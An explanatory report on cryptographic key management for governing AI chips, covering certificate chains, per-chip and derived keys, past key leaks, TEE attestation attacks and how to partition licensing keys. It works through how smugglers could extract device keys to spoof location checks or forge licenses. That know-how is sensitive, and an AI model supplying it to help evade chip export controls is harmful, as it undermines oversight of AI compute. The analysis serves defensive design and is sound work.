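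The index of Nvidia's device certificate site lists a root and two levels of intermediates beneath it. The company's guides to the networking equipment around the GPUs explain who holds each level. In the switch tray guide, Nvidia describes a common root, a second-level key stored at headquarters, and third-level keys, held at the manufacturing facilities, that certify individual devices. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* shows the same pattern for the switch tray of one rack system, with one second-level certificate for the product and several numbered certificates below it.

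According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the first three levels of certificates for the ConnectX-9 network card are in the software image that the cards share. The fourth goes into write-protected memory during manufacture, and the card generates the rest each time it starts. Nvidia explains that on the earlier ConnectX-8, the certificates after the fourth level contain hashes of the card's firmware, and the key for the sixth and last level signs the measurements.

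| Level | What shares it |
|---|---|
| 1, root | Many product lines |
| 2, intermediate | One product |
| 3, intermediate | Devices certified at one facility |
| 4, device certificate | One device |
| 5 and 6, startup certificates | One device running particular firmware |

This table combines the switch-tray and network-card guides. GPUs probably follow much the same pattern, given the index of device certificates.

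A thief who stole a third-level key could certify unlimited fake devices as products of one facility. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports in real time whether a device's identity certificate is still valid, so Nvidia could revoke the stolen key's certificate. But that would also break the certificate chain of every genuine device from the same facility, and those devices' own certificates are stored in memory that can't be rewritten. The theft of an intermediate key for licenses does less lasting damage, because legitimate chips soon need new licenses anyway and can get them from a replacement key. For identity keys, Nvidia would have to distinguish the devices it certified before the theft from those the thief invented. Its manufacturing records could help, if the thief didn't gain access to them too.

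### Vendor and owner keys in Caliptra

Caliptra is a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks firmware and proves the chip's identity. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips, according to CHIPS Alliance. Every Caliptra firmware package needs signatures from both the vendor that makes the chip and the owner that runs it.

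For firmware, Caliptra uses a list of root keys and no intermediate keys. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for the unalterable startup code, gives the vendor up to four elliptic-curve keys, plus a quantum-resistant set of either 32 hash-based keys or four ML-DSA keys. The full list is delivered with the firmware, and the chip stores only a 384-bit hash of it in fuses.

1. It hashes the vendor's key list and compares the result with the fuses.
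2. It confirms that the keys in use are on the list and that no fuse marks them as revoked.
3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner's stored hash, if there is one.
4. It verifies two vendor signatures and two owner signatures, one elliptic-curve and one quantum-resistant from each party.
5. It checks the firmware's contents against hashes in the signed header, and the version number against the rollback counter.

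If a thief steals one of the vendor's elliptic-curve keys, burning a single fuse disables it, and the vendor moves to the next key on the list. As with a firmware update, this repair works only on chips whose owners cooperate. Caliptra's attestations record which vendor key the chip is using, so an outsider who checks them can at least refuse to deal with chips that still use the stolen one. The vendor must choose all four keys before the chip leaves the factory. If it stores them in the same building, a thief could steal all of them at once. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the hash-based keys in several HSMs in different places.

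The second signature protects the owner. If the owner's hash is in place, a thief who has only the vendor's keys cannot install firmware on a data center's chips, and so cannot disable them that way. The second signature does not stop an owner who wants to escape a restriction, because that owner already has the owner keys and needs only the vendor's. For it to protect a licensing rule, a regulator would have to hold the second set of keys, and the owner would lose its veto over updates.

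Caliptra's identity certificates form a chain. The vendor's provisioning key, held in an HSM connected to the production line, certifies each chip's identity key. Below that key, the chip certifies a second key, which can include random data supplied by the owner, and then further keys tied to the firmware it is running. The identity key and every key below it belong to one chip, whereas the vendor's firmware-key hash can be the same for a whole model and the owner's hash can be the same for all of that owner's chips.

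Each identity certificate also allows its key to certify other keys. If a designer used the manufacturer's root for both identities and licenses, a chip that accepted any valid chain would accept a license signed by a key that another chip had certified. Only the third of the five checks, which covers what the certificate allows, would prevent this.

Like DigiNotar, the production-line HSM would certify an impostor if it signed every request it received. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that in Caliptra 1.0 an attacker between the chip and the HSM could have submitted their own request. In the current process, each request carries a code computed from a secret inside Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the HSM checks that code before it signs.

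A chip's root keys should be counted to include those for debugging, which gives engineers deep access to the hardware. Caliptra can store a separate key hash for each of up to eight levels of access. A debugging permit contains the chip's identifier and a fresh random number, so it works on only one chip and only once. But anyone with the permit's signing key could produce permits for every chip that stores the matching hash. Caliptra wipes its own secrets before it opens for debugging, but a governance mechanism elsewhere on the chip might not wipe its secrets.

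### The cost in silicon

Checking a chain requires little of an AI chip's area and little time. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter, while the H100 covers about 814 square millimeters. CHIPS Alliance reports that Caliptra starts and generates its certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

Petrie's 2025 design has much less room for each circuit because it repeats the check in thousands of places. Each circuit has a budget of 40,000 transistors, and the signature checker uses about 36,000 of them (9,000 logic gates at four transistors each). He calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up 0.5% of an H100. Ten thousand copies of Caliptra would take up about three H100s.

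The circuits can't share one chain checker, since each treats everything outside itself as untrusted. Each would need to do three more things:

- **Check a second signature.** The same checker can run twice, which takes longer but needs little extra space.
- **Read a certificate.** Web-style certificates have fields of varying length and need a complicated parser. Caliptra avoids one by using fixed-length templates when it generates certificates, and a license certificate could have a fixed layout too.
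- **Hold the intermediate key.** Keys of the size Caliptra uses take 768 bits. At six transistors per bit, a common figure for on-chip memory, that is about 4,600 transistors, or 12% of the budget.

A chain looks feasible with elliptic curves. Even if it doubled the size of every circuit, 10,000 circuits would take up only 1% of the chip. Petrie wants some of the circuits to resist quantum attacks, but quantum-resistant signatures are harder to fit. An ML-DSA public key in Caliptra is 2,592 bytes, and storing one would take about 124,000 transistors, three times the transistor budget, not counting the circuitry to use it. A hash-based root key would fit more easily at 48 bytes, but its signatures are 1,620 bytes long and each circuit would have to process them piece by piece.

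A few spare root keys would be a safeguard that needs less circuitry, because a hardwired bit takes only about one transistor. But the circuit must also keep a record of revoked keys when the power is off, and Petrie's main design has no permanent writable memory. His alternative for circuits without random number generators does have such memory, and he estimates that 2,000 one-time-writable bits would cover five years of daily licenses. Revoking a key would take one more bit. No published AI chip design combines spare keys with revocation in circuits this small.

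### Is any central key a single point of failure?

Nvidia objects to the whole approach. In August 2025, it published a statement arguing that building a kill switch into a chip creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and it cited the Clipper chip as a precedent.

The US government introduced the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen in. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favors governance mechanisms in AI chips, treats Clipper as a warning and describes its privacy and security flaws as severe. Nobody is known to have stolen Clipper's keys, and the scheme didn't depend on one central key. Each chip had its own key, split between two agencies. The best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, was a checksum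 short enough that users could forge the data identifying a chip's key. They could then keep the encryption and stop the government from listening in. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it. Clipper is therefore good evidence that a mandated mechanism can have flaws its designers missed and that buyers may refuse it, but it is weak evidence about stolen keys.

Nvidia's argument also applies to its own keys. A thief with the company's firmware-signing key could already disable chips by getting malicious firmware installed. Nvidia's identity system is centralized too. For the separate security chips on some of its boards, Nvidia states that every certificate leads back to an Nvidia root and that it does not support anyone else's. A governance key would still add a new risk because a second organization would hold power over the chips, and under licensing a chip would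 stop working unless that organization kept signing.

One response is to give each chip several independent root keys. The benefit depends on how many the chip requires. Suppose a chip has three root keys, each with an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year.

| The chip accepts a certificate signed by | Chance that a thief can forge one | What happens if the holders lose one key |
|---|---|---|
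| Any one root | 3% | Nothing |
| Any two roots | 0.03% | Nothing |
| All three roots | 0.0001% | Chips stop when their current certificates and licenses run out |

Adding root keys that each work alone makes theft more likely to succeed, while requiring more than one key makes it much less likely. The second result holds only if the thefts are independent. A shared failure, meaning one event that compromises several separate keys, would make the risk higher than calculated. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that a flaw in the same brand of HSM exposes all three keys, the probability in the bottom row rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

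The hardware in Petrie's 2025 design could itself enforce a requirement for several root keys. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of circuit in each chip so that one flaw can't unlock them all. If half the circuits trusted one root key and half trusted another, a thief with one key could unlock only half of them. Petrie doesn't propose this split.

Quorum signing, in which several parties must approve each signature, gives similar protection and works better for the root key than for the daily licenses. Officials from three countries can meet four times a year and read what they are signing. At 58 licenses a second, three automated servers would have to approve requests without anyone reading them, and a false request that passes one server's checks might pass all three.

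Another option is to build chips that can only attest, so that someone who steals a key can forge reports but can't send the chips commands. CNAS recommends that policymakers start with mechanisms that are ready now, such as checking which country a chip is in, and do more research on the higher-stakes ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) urges caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

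Attestation can also work without a single central root. The Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data center hardware, describes devices that several organizations certify, each under its own root. A checker that trusts only one of them is unaffected if another's key is compromised. Nvidia's ConnectX-9 can store customers' own certificate chains, and CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra separate credentials for the vendor, the owner and a tenant renting the machine.

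Nvidia's objection is weak against chips that only attest, and against intermediate keys whose certificates set tight limits and expire soon. It remains strong against the root key of a licensing system, because vaults and quorums only make theft less likely. A thief could license every chip that trusts the root key, and if that key is hardwired with no spare, nobody could repair the chips remotely. Permanently losing the root key would be worse for honest owners than its theft, because their chips would stop working once the last certificates expired.

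## Keys unique to each chip

Holders of root and intermediate keys can keep them in vaults and on guarded servers, but a chip's owner can spend years trying to extract the secret inside it. If every chip of a model, generation or batch holds the same secret (a class key), anyone who extracts it from one chip has it for all of them. Giving each chip its own secret limits the loss to one chip, provided that nobody can steal the whole collection of secrets from somewhere else.

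### The key that AMD's processors shared

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor, and AMD's processors are supposed to load a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. In early 2025, researchers at Google disclosed that the signature check relied on the same key in every processor from AMD's first Zen generation, released in 2017, through at least the fourth. Each processor needed the key to perform the check, so AMD shipped a copy to every customer. The key was also a worked example in a US standards document that anyone could download.

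Someone who knew the key and controlled a machine could make its processor accept microcode that AMD had never signed, even though AMD's private signing key stayed secret. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, malicious microcode could load even under SEV-SNP, the AMD feature meant to protect a cloud customer's data from the company running the server. AMD fixed the check with an update, and a customer can use a server's attestation to tell whether it has the fix. But the server's operator has to install the update, and an operator who wants to run unsigned microcode has no reason to install it.

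Ordinary signatures avoid this problem because the chip stores only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Petrie chose ordinary signatures for the main version of his 2025 off-switch partly because an attacker who scans the chip would find no secret to steal. But a chip does need its own secret to prove its identity. In some designs, it also checks licenses with a secret it shares with the issuer instead of a public key.

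### Generated, injected or derived

A chip can generate its own private key, either by running a random number generator once or by measuring tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits (a physical unclonable function, or PUF). It gives the factory only the matching public key, and the factory signs a certificate for it. The private key never exists outside the chip, so intruders at the factory can't learn the keys of chips that have already left. They can still certify fake chips if the factory holds a certifying key.

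Giving each chip its own key limits the damage only if the keys are generated securely. In 2017, researchers found that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating private keys that outsiders could work out from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards because the same faulty software had generated all their keys, even though each card's key was unique.

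A factory can instead create the secret on its own computer and inject it, usually by burning it into the chip's fuses. The chip then needs no generator, and the issuer can keep a copy. It has to keep one if the secret is symmetric, meaning the same value both produces and checks a message. The copies are then worth more to a thief than any single chip. RSA Security, an American company, sold small devices that displayed login codes computed from a secret unique to each device, and it kept records of the secrets. In March 2011, intruders broke into the company and stole information without needing to open any of the roughly 40 million devices in use. In June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor, and offered replacement devices to most of its customers.

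The third method derives each chip's secret from one master secret and the chip's serial number. The issuer can recompute a chip's secret when needed, so it doesn't have to store a copy. Extracting one chip's secret still exposes only that chip, but someone who steals the master secret can compute the secret of every chip, including chips not yet made.

| Method | Breach of one chip | Breach of the factory | Breach of the issuer's database |
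|---|---|---|---|
| Generated in the chip | That chip | No existing secrets, but the thief may be able to certify fake chips | Public keys only |
| Injected | That chip | Secrets written during the breach, and any old ones the factory has not erased | Every chip whose secret the issuer keeps |
| Derived | That chip | Every chip, if the factory holds the master secret; otherwise the same as for injected secrets | Every chip, if the thief gets the master secret |

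Generation is the safest of the three for identity keys, because the issuer needs only the public key. For symmetric license secrets, the issuer must produce the same value as the chip, so it has to hold either a copy of every secret or the master secret.

Manufacturers often know more of a chip's secrets than they need to. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer of such a processor knows its attestation key or the secret that key is derived from. Intel puts two secrets into each processor that has SGX, its version of a TEE. It keeps a database of the secrets that support attestation and tries to erase every trace of those that protect users' stored data.

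Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses during production, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. This could mean that the factory injects the key or that the chip generates and then stores it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, the chip uses this permanent identity key to certify a separate attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The chip signs its reports with the attestation key, which changes when the firmware does. After an update, a thief who had only the old attestation key could no longer impersonate the chip to anyone who requires the new firmware, but a thief with the identity key could certify a new attestation key.

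Splitting certification among several keys further limits the damage from a factory breach. Nvidia has several certifying entities for its switch trays at each manufacturing facility, so someone who stole one entity's key could make fake devices only in that entity's name.

### The arithmetic of derived keys

The standard way to derive a key uses HMAC, a function that mixes a secret and a message into a short output. Without the secret, nobody can feasibly predict the output for a new message, and the outputs don't reveal the secret. With $M$ for the master secret and $\mathrm{ID}_i$ for the serial number of chip $i$,

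$$K_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(M, \mathrm{ID}_i)$$

An owner who extracts $K_i$ can compute neither $M$ nor the key of any other chip.

Petrie's off-switch shows how many secrets a fleet might need. He suggests adding some circuits that check licenses with a 256-bit symmetric key, in case quantum computers break public-key signatures. He also advises making each stored secret different, so that scanning one circuit does not unlock many. One of his calculations assumes 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips. If all of them used symmetric keys, the issuer would have to store

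$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ GB}$$

of secrets. A thief could carry that away on a memory stick. With derivation, the issuer would need only a 32-byte master secret, and it could compute the key of circuit $j$ on chip $i$ as

$$K_{i,j} = \mathrm{HMAC}(M, \mathrm{ID}_i \,\|\, j)$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A computer that performs a million derivations a second could regenerate all 32 GB in about 17 minutes.

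The short master secret is easier to guard because it fits in an HSM and never has to leave. The 32 GB list would have to be encrypted and kept on ordinary storage, with the decryption key in an HSM. A thief would then need both the list and the decryption key, whereas the master secret is enough by itself. Neither arrangement protects against an intruder who controls the server that sends requests to the HSM, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

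Petrie describes a circuit that uses no cryptography and is meant to stay secure even if somebody breaks the cryptographic algorithms. The factory programs each circuit with 10,000 random bits and gives the issuer a copy. Each license has to reveal 50 of those bits, which the circuit picks at random. The issuer has to store its copy, because deriving the bits from a master secret would make the circuit depend on a cryptographic algorithm. For 1,000 such circuits on each of a million chips, the copies would take up 1.25 terabytes.

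### Payment terminals

Card payment terminals have used derived keys for decades. Each terminal encrypts customers' PINs so that only the payment processor can read them. Criminals can steal terminals from shops or open them up, and an AI chip faces a similar risk because its owner may want its secrets. The payment industry addresses this risk with a scheme called derived unique key per transaction (DUKPT).

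1. The payment processor keeps a master secret, the base derivation key, in an HSM.
2. Before a terminal goes to a shop, a secure facility derives an initial key from the base key and the terminal's serial number, and loads it into the terminal. The base key never enters the terminal.
3. The terminal derives a set of future keys from the initial key and erases the initial key.
4. For each transaction, it encrypts the PIN with a new key, then erases that key and anything else that would let it compute the key again.
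5. It sends the encrypted PIN along with its serial number and a transaction counter. The processor uses these and the base key to recompute the transaction key and decrypt the PIN.

The keys branch like a tree. In the older version of the scheme, the terminal can use about a million keys, and the processor can reach any of them from the initial key in at most ten derivations. If each key instead came directly from the one before it, the processor might need hundreds of thousands of derivations to read one PIN.

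A thief who opens a terminal gets the keys for its future transactions, while its past transactions and those of every other terminal stay secret. But a thief who steals the base key can read every PIN from every terminal that depends on it, including PINs in old recordings of traffic.

AI chips could use the same kind of erasure for attestation. If a chip replaced its signing key every month and erased the old one, someone who extracted the December key could not forge a report of where the chip was in March, so an auditor could still trust the older records. Erasure would do little for licenses, since nobody gains from forging a license for a month that has passed. Erasure also requires rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power, which the circuits in Petrie's main design don't have.

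### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Under the original scheme, the licensing authority gave each device a public identifier and 40 secret numbers, which it computed from a master table. With $T$ for the table and $v_i$ for the identifier, written as a column of 40 zeros and ones, the secrets were

$$k_i = T v_i \bmod 2^{56}$$

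The table had 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers, about 11 kilobytes. Somebody published it on the internet in September 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it worked.

Every device had its own keys, but anyone with the table could now compute them. HDCP could circulate a list of identifiers to blacklist devices whose keys had leaked, but the leak of the table made this useless, because a pirate could choose a new identifier whenever the old one was blacklisted. Any arrangement of 20 ones and 20 zeros was valid, so there were about 138 billion to choose from. The authority could not change the table without cutting off the televisions and players that people already owned. Later versions of HDCP use public-key certificates.

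Researchers warned in 2001 that the keys of about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct HDCP's table, because each device's secrets were simple sums of numbers from it. Nobody has publicly established whether the 2010 table came from such a reconstruction or from the authority's own records. HMAC is a one-way function, so an attacker could extract the keys from a thousand chips and still not learn the master secret.

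### Why a chip ID does not contain a stolen signing key

The chip ID in a license stops other chips from using a copy of it. But every chip checks the signature with the same public key, so a thief who has the signing key can sign a license for any chip ID.

To limit the damage, the check itself has to depend on something unique to each chip. With symmetric keys, the issuer attaches a tag $t = \mathrm{HMAC}(K_i, m)$ to the license $m$, and chip $i$ recomputes the tag with its own key $K_i$. A thief who has the keys of 50 chips can then license only those 50 chips. But the issuer needs every chip's key to write licenses, so breaking into the issuer is as damaging as stealing the signing key would be in a signature-based system. The chips also now contain secrets worth extracting. Replacing the signature with unique symmetric keys therefore makes the system slightly weaker overall.

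Requiring both a signature and a symmetric tag is stronger, if different organizations hold the two kinds of key. A regulator could sign each license and the manufacturer could add the tag. A thief with only the regulator's key or only the manufacturer's master secret couldn't license any chip. This arrangement would also give the manufacturer a veto over every license, which Petrie wanted to avoid in the 2024 paper. Petrie's mixture of circuits would offer similar protection, because a stolen signing key would satisfy only the public-key circuits, and the symmetric ones would still block the operations they control. A separately held list of symmetric keys would be a second barrier against theft, although Petrie doesn't present it as one.

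### What an extracted device key does to a location check

Location checks based on communication delays depend on device keys, because the chip has to prove its identity when it answers the trusted server. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Petrie says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key.

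In a location check based on response time, a quick reply shows only that something holding the device key is nearby. Suppose an owner extracts the key from a chip registered in an approved country, copies it to a cheap server there and sends the chip abroad. The server replies quickly with a valid signature and passes the check. Without the key, the owner would have to relay each request to the chip and back, and the extra delay would reveal that the chip was far away.

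Unique keys limit the damage to one chip only if the verifier, the party that checks the reports, does more than confirm that a key has a valid certificate from the manufacturer. Otherwise, the owner can copy one extracted key to 10,000 machines, and all of them will pass as genuine. The verifier should keep a record of each key's owner and registered location, and reject any report that doesn't match. It should also raise an alarm if a key appears in two places within less time than it would take to move the chip between them.

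The verifier can do this only if it can tell chips apart, which reduces the owner's privacy. Intel once used a form of attestation in which a processor signed as an anonymous member of a large group. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract a processor's signing key. They pointed out that this undermined trust in the whole system, because a verifier could not tell the stolen key's signatures from those of uncompromised machines.

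### The 2025 attack on attestation keys

In October 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a modern server could extract secrets from its TEE. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, while earlier work had suggested about $170,000.

| Target | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel server processors | The key that certifies a machine's attestations, from machines with fully trusted status | Forging any attestation report for Intel's SGX and TDX |
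| AMD's Zen 5 server processors | Signing keys from a program in a protected virtual machine | Signing as that program |
| Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs | No GPU key | Passing off another computer's GPU attestation as their own while running work without protection |
| Secret Network, a blockchain | A master key shared by all the machines that run the network | Reading the network's confidential data |

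Nvidia's system failed even though the GPU's key stayed secret. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the system relies on the processor's trusted execution environment to verify the machine around the GPU, so a forged processor report let them pass off a GPU in a different computer as part of their own machine. An AI chip regulator who checked only the GPU's signature would not know which machine was using the chip.

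The Secret Network result is another class-key failure. Each processor had a unique attestation key, but the network gave every participating machine the same master key. The researchers obtained that master key through a single machine and did not need the machine's attestation key to do so.

Both processor makers declined to treat the attack as a product flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair existing processors with an update. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence at the time of the disclosure that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

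The vendors' position makes sense for cloud computing, where customers trust the company running the data center to guard the machines. It is a serious problem for chip governance because the regulator is mainly trying to check the person with physical access, and the guarantee behind these attestations doesn't cover attacks by that person.

Fabricked, a 2026 attack published at the USENIX Security conference, does not require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect, and forge attestation reports. The researchers said it worked every time. The attack produces false reports without copying the key, so giving each chip a unique key does not stop it.

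### Tying a key to an owner and a place

An attestation shows which chip signed it but not where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's device identity, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls TEE attestations "location-oblivious". After TEE.fail, several groups proposed ways to add location information.

Sakurai's method uses a second certificate. The organization that runs a machine reads the processor's unique ID from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then signs a certificate stating that the processor belongs to it. A verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then the organization's certificate, and finally whether both contain the same ID. A stolen key fails this test on any other organization's machines, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the ID of the processor it came from. The added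 check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. If the organization sells the machine or suspects a theft, it can revoke its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

Intel had already proposed something similar for its own processors, despite calling the attacks out of scope. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The statement must have an expiry date, but Intel's software sets it five years ahead by default. If a company sold a machine after a year, the statement could name the wrong owner for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

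These methods assume that the organization signing the certificate is honest. *Proof of Cloud* argues that cloud providers would not attack their own data centers because it would ruin their reputations. That may be true of a large cloud company, but not of the shell companies that smuggle chips. According to an analyst quoted by Transformer, these companies import GPUs into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. Such a company would willingly sign a certificate for every chip it was about to smuggle. *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes more generally that nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence, and recommends a neutral host.

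For AI chips, a neutral party would at least have to sign the ownership statement. Intel's format permits this, since the signer and the owner can be different organizations. According to Sakurai, the Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by having several independent organizations maintain a public register that links processor IDs to locations. Their methods include visiting machines in person, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai considers this costly, which would matter for a fleet of millions of chips.

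Even a good register won't reveal that an owner has moved a chip if the owner leaves its key behind for an impostor to use. The impostor answers from the registered location under the registered owner's name, and no duplicate appears because the real chip never reports. An inspector could detect the move by opening the server and finding the chip missing, or the verifier could test something about the chip other than its key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes using small timing differences between individual GPUs as a second identity. An impostor with only the key would lack the right timings, though it might be able to replay or imitate them.

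The owner must extract a key from every chip it wants to move. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If one technician could extract one key a day, ten technicians would need 1,000 days for 10,000 chips. That rate is an assumption, since TEE.fail extracted keys from processors and not from AI chips. If a flaw exposed device keys to software, one program could collect the keys of an entire data center in hours, and unique keys would protect the fleet little better than a class key.

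## Dividing the fleet by batch, customer and region

Device keys don't help when someone steals the key that signs licenses, because every chip in the fleet may accept licenses signed with it. Petrie's 2025 off-switch paper therefore recommends different authorization keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. The recommendation is a single line in a list of countermeasures, and Petrie doesn't say how large a batch should be.

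A partition is a group of chips that accepts licenses only from its own issuing key. It can be a manufacturing batch, one customer's chips, one region's chips, or chips picked at random. How the chips are grouped can affect a thief's gain more than the number of partitions does.

### What more keys change

Suppose a regulator divides $N$ = 5 million chips evenly into $k$ partitions. Each year, thieves have an independent chance $p$ = 1% of stealing any given key. The 1% is an assumption, since there is no AI chip licensing system from which to measure it. Each theft exposes $N/k$ chips, meaning that the thief can sign licenses those chips will accept. Thieves steal $kp$ keys in an average year, so the expected exposure is

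$$kp \times \frac{N}{k} = pN = 50{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The number of keys cancels out. Partitions leave the average loss where it was and change how it is spread over the years:

$$P(\text{at least one theft}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{total loss}) = p^k$$

| Partitions | Chips in each | At least one theft in a year | Loss of a tenth of the fleet or more | Loss of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
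| 1 | 5,000,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 500,000 | 9.6% | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ |
| 50 | 100,000 | 39.5% | 0.015% | $10^{-100}$ |
| 500 | 10,000 | 99.3% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With one key, the regulator has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. With 50 keys, at least one is stolen in about two years out of five, and in roughly three quarters of those years only one is stolen. Dividing the fleet among ten keys makes total loss almost impossible, but it makes a loss of at least half a million chips nearly ten times as likely as with a single key.

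The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that a key is no harder to protect when there are 49 others. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, compare computer makers that use few firmware keys with those that use many. They found six different master keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's. They write that a small number of keys is easier to manage and secure, while a large number is harder to track but limits how many devices one theft affects. If the regulator's staff had too many keys to protect well, and each of the 50 had a 2% yearly risk as a result, the expected exposure would double to 100,000 chips.

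### Shared failures

The tiny numbers in the last column also depend on the thefts being independent. Let $q$ be the yearly probability of a shared failure, such as a break-in at a building that holds all the keys. Then

$$P(\text{total loss}) = q + (1-q)\,p^k \geq q$$

With $q$ = 0.1%, a fleet with one key has a 1.1% yearly chance of total loss. A second key cuts that to 0.11%, and a third cuts it to 0.1001%. The remaining 47 keys barely lower it, because the probability can't fall below $q$, but they do reduce the number of chips exposed by an ordinary theft. The expected exposure rises slightly, to about 55,000 chips, and still doesn't depend on the number of partitions.

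The regulator can lower this floor by storing the keys in separate places. Suppose it puts ten keys in each of five facilities, and each facility has an independent 0.1% yearly risk of a break-in that exposes everything inside. The yearly chance of at least one break-in is now about 0.5%, but each break-in exposes 1 million chips instead of 5 million. As with dividing the chips among more keys, losses become smaller but more likely, and the expected loss from break-ins stays at 5,000 chips a year. A flaw shared by all five facilities, such as one in their HSM model or signing software, can still cause a total loss. A stolen root key or firmware-signing key would also bypass every partition.

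In April 2023, a ransomware group broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and later published 1.5 terabytes of its data. Four of the leaked private keys were for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's startup firmware against a hash fused into the hardware. According to Matrosov and Pagani, those four keys covered 116 MSI devices, or 29 each on average. Another 27 keys, which signed firmware images, covered 57 products, or about two each. MSI had divided its image-signing keys finely, but this did not limit the damage because the thieves took them all in the same breach.

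The same leak contained an Intel key that affected 14 devices from several manufacturers, so the theft also harmed companies the thieves had never attacked. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025, because a manufacturer can't easily change the hash once it is in the hardware.

### When the trade is worth making

If every additional chip that a thief can use adds the same amount of harm, partitions don't reduce the expected harm, but they do make thefts more frequent. A regulator with 50 keys should expect a theft every other year on average, and each one would bring an investigation, a replacement key and some loss of public trust. If those consequences are about the same for a small theft as for a large one, a single key is the better choice.

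Partitions pay off when harm grows faster than the number of chips. Suppose it grows with the square of the number exposed, $X$. Without shared failures, the average of the square is

$$E[X^2] = N^2\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{k} + p^2\right)$$

Going from one key to 50 makes this about 34 times smaller. The square is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the harm from AI chips does grow this way. Petrie's off-switch targets misuse of 10,000 chips or more, and Aarne and Petrie expect that anyone evading rules on AI development would need to compromise many chips. They accept that malicious actors might still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could probably still govern the most powerful models. On that view, 25 thieves with 400 chips each are much less dangerous than one thief with 10,000, unless they pool their chips.

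A partition of 100,000 chips is still ten times Petrie's threshold of 10,000. To keep every partition below that threshold, the regulator would need more than 500 keys and would lose about five a year. But a forged license is useless without the chip it names, so the regulator should limit the number of chips that both accept the stolen key and are in the wrong hands.

### A thief with 20,000 diverted chips

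Consider a smuggler who has 20,000 diverted chips from a fleet with 50 equal partitions, and who can steal one key.

If the partitions are manufacturing batches, the chips may all accept the same key, since chips made together often ship together. The smuggler finds out which key that is, steals it and unlocks all 20,000. If the regulator assigned chips to partitions at random, any one key unlocks about

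$$\frac{20{,}000}{50} = 400 \text{ chips}$$

The standard deviation is about 20, so the result will almost always be between 340 and 460. A smuggler who wants 10,000 working chips would need around 25 keys.

A smuggler who steals a key blindly gets an average of 400 chips under either rule. Under the batch rule, that average comes from a one in 50 chance of getting 20,000 chips. Random assignment helps because a real thief would choose which key to steal, and it leaves nothing to gain from that choice.

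Random assignment cuts the yearly chance that this smuggler can run 10,000 or more chips from about 1.1% to about 0.1%. Under the batch rule, the smuggler can do this if thieves steal the one matching key or a shared failure exposes all the keys. Under random assignment, the chance of 25 independent thefts in a year is around $10^{-36}$, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the 0.1% chance of a shared failure.

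| Rule | Chips that one well-chosen key unlocks | What it has going for it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Up to 20,000 | It fits the way factories work |
| Customer | 20,000 if one customer diverted them all, fewer if several did | Each customer deals with one issuer |
| Region | Probably 20,000, unless the smuggler bought in several regions | Each government can hold its own key |
| Random | About 400 | It spreads any shipment across all the keys |

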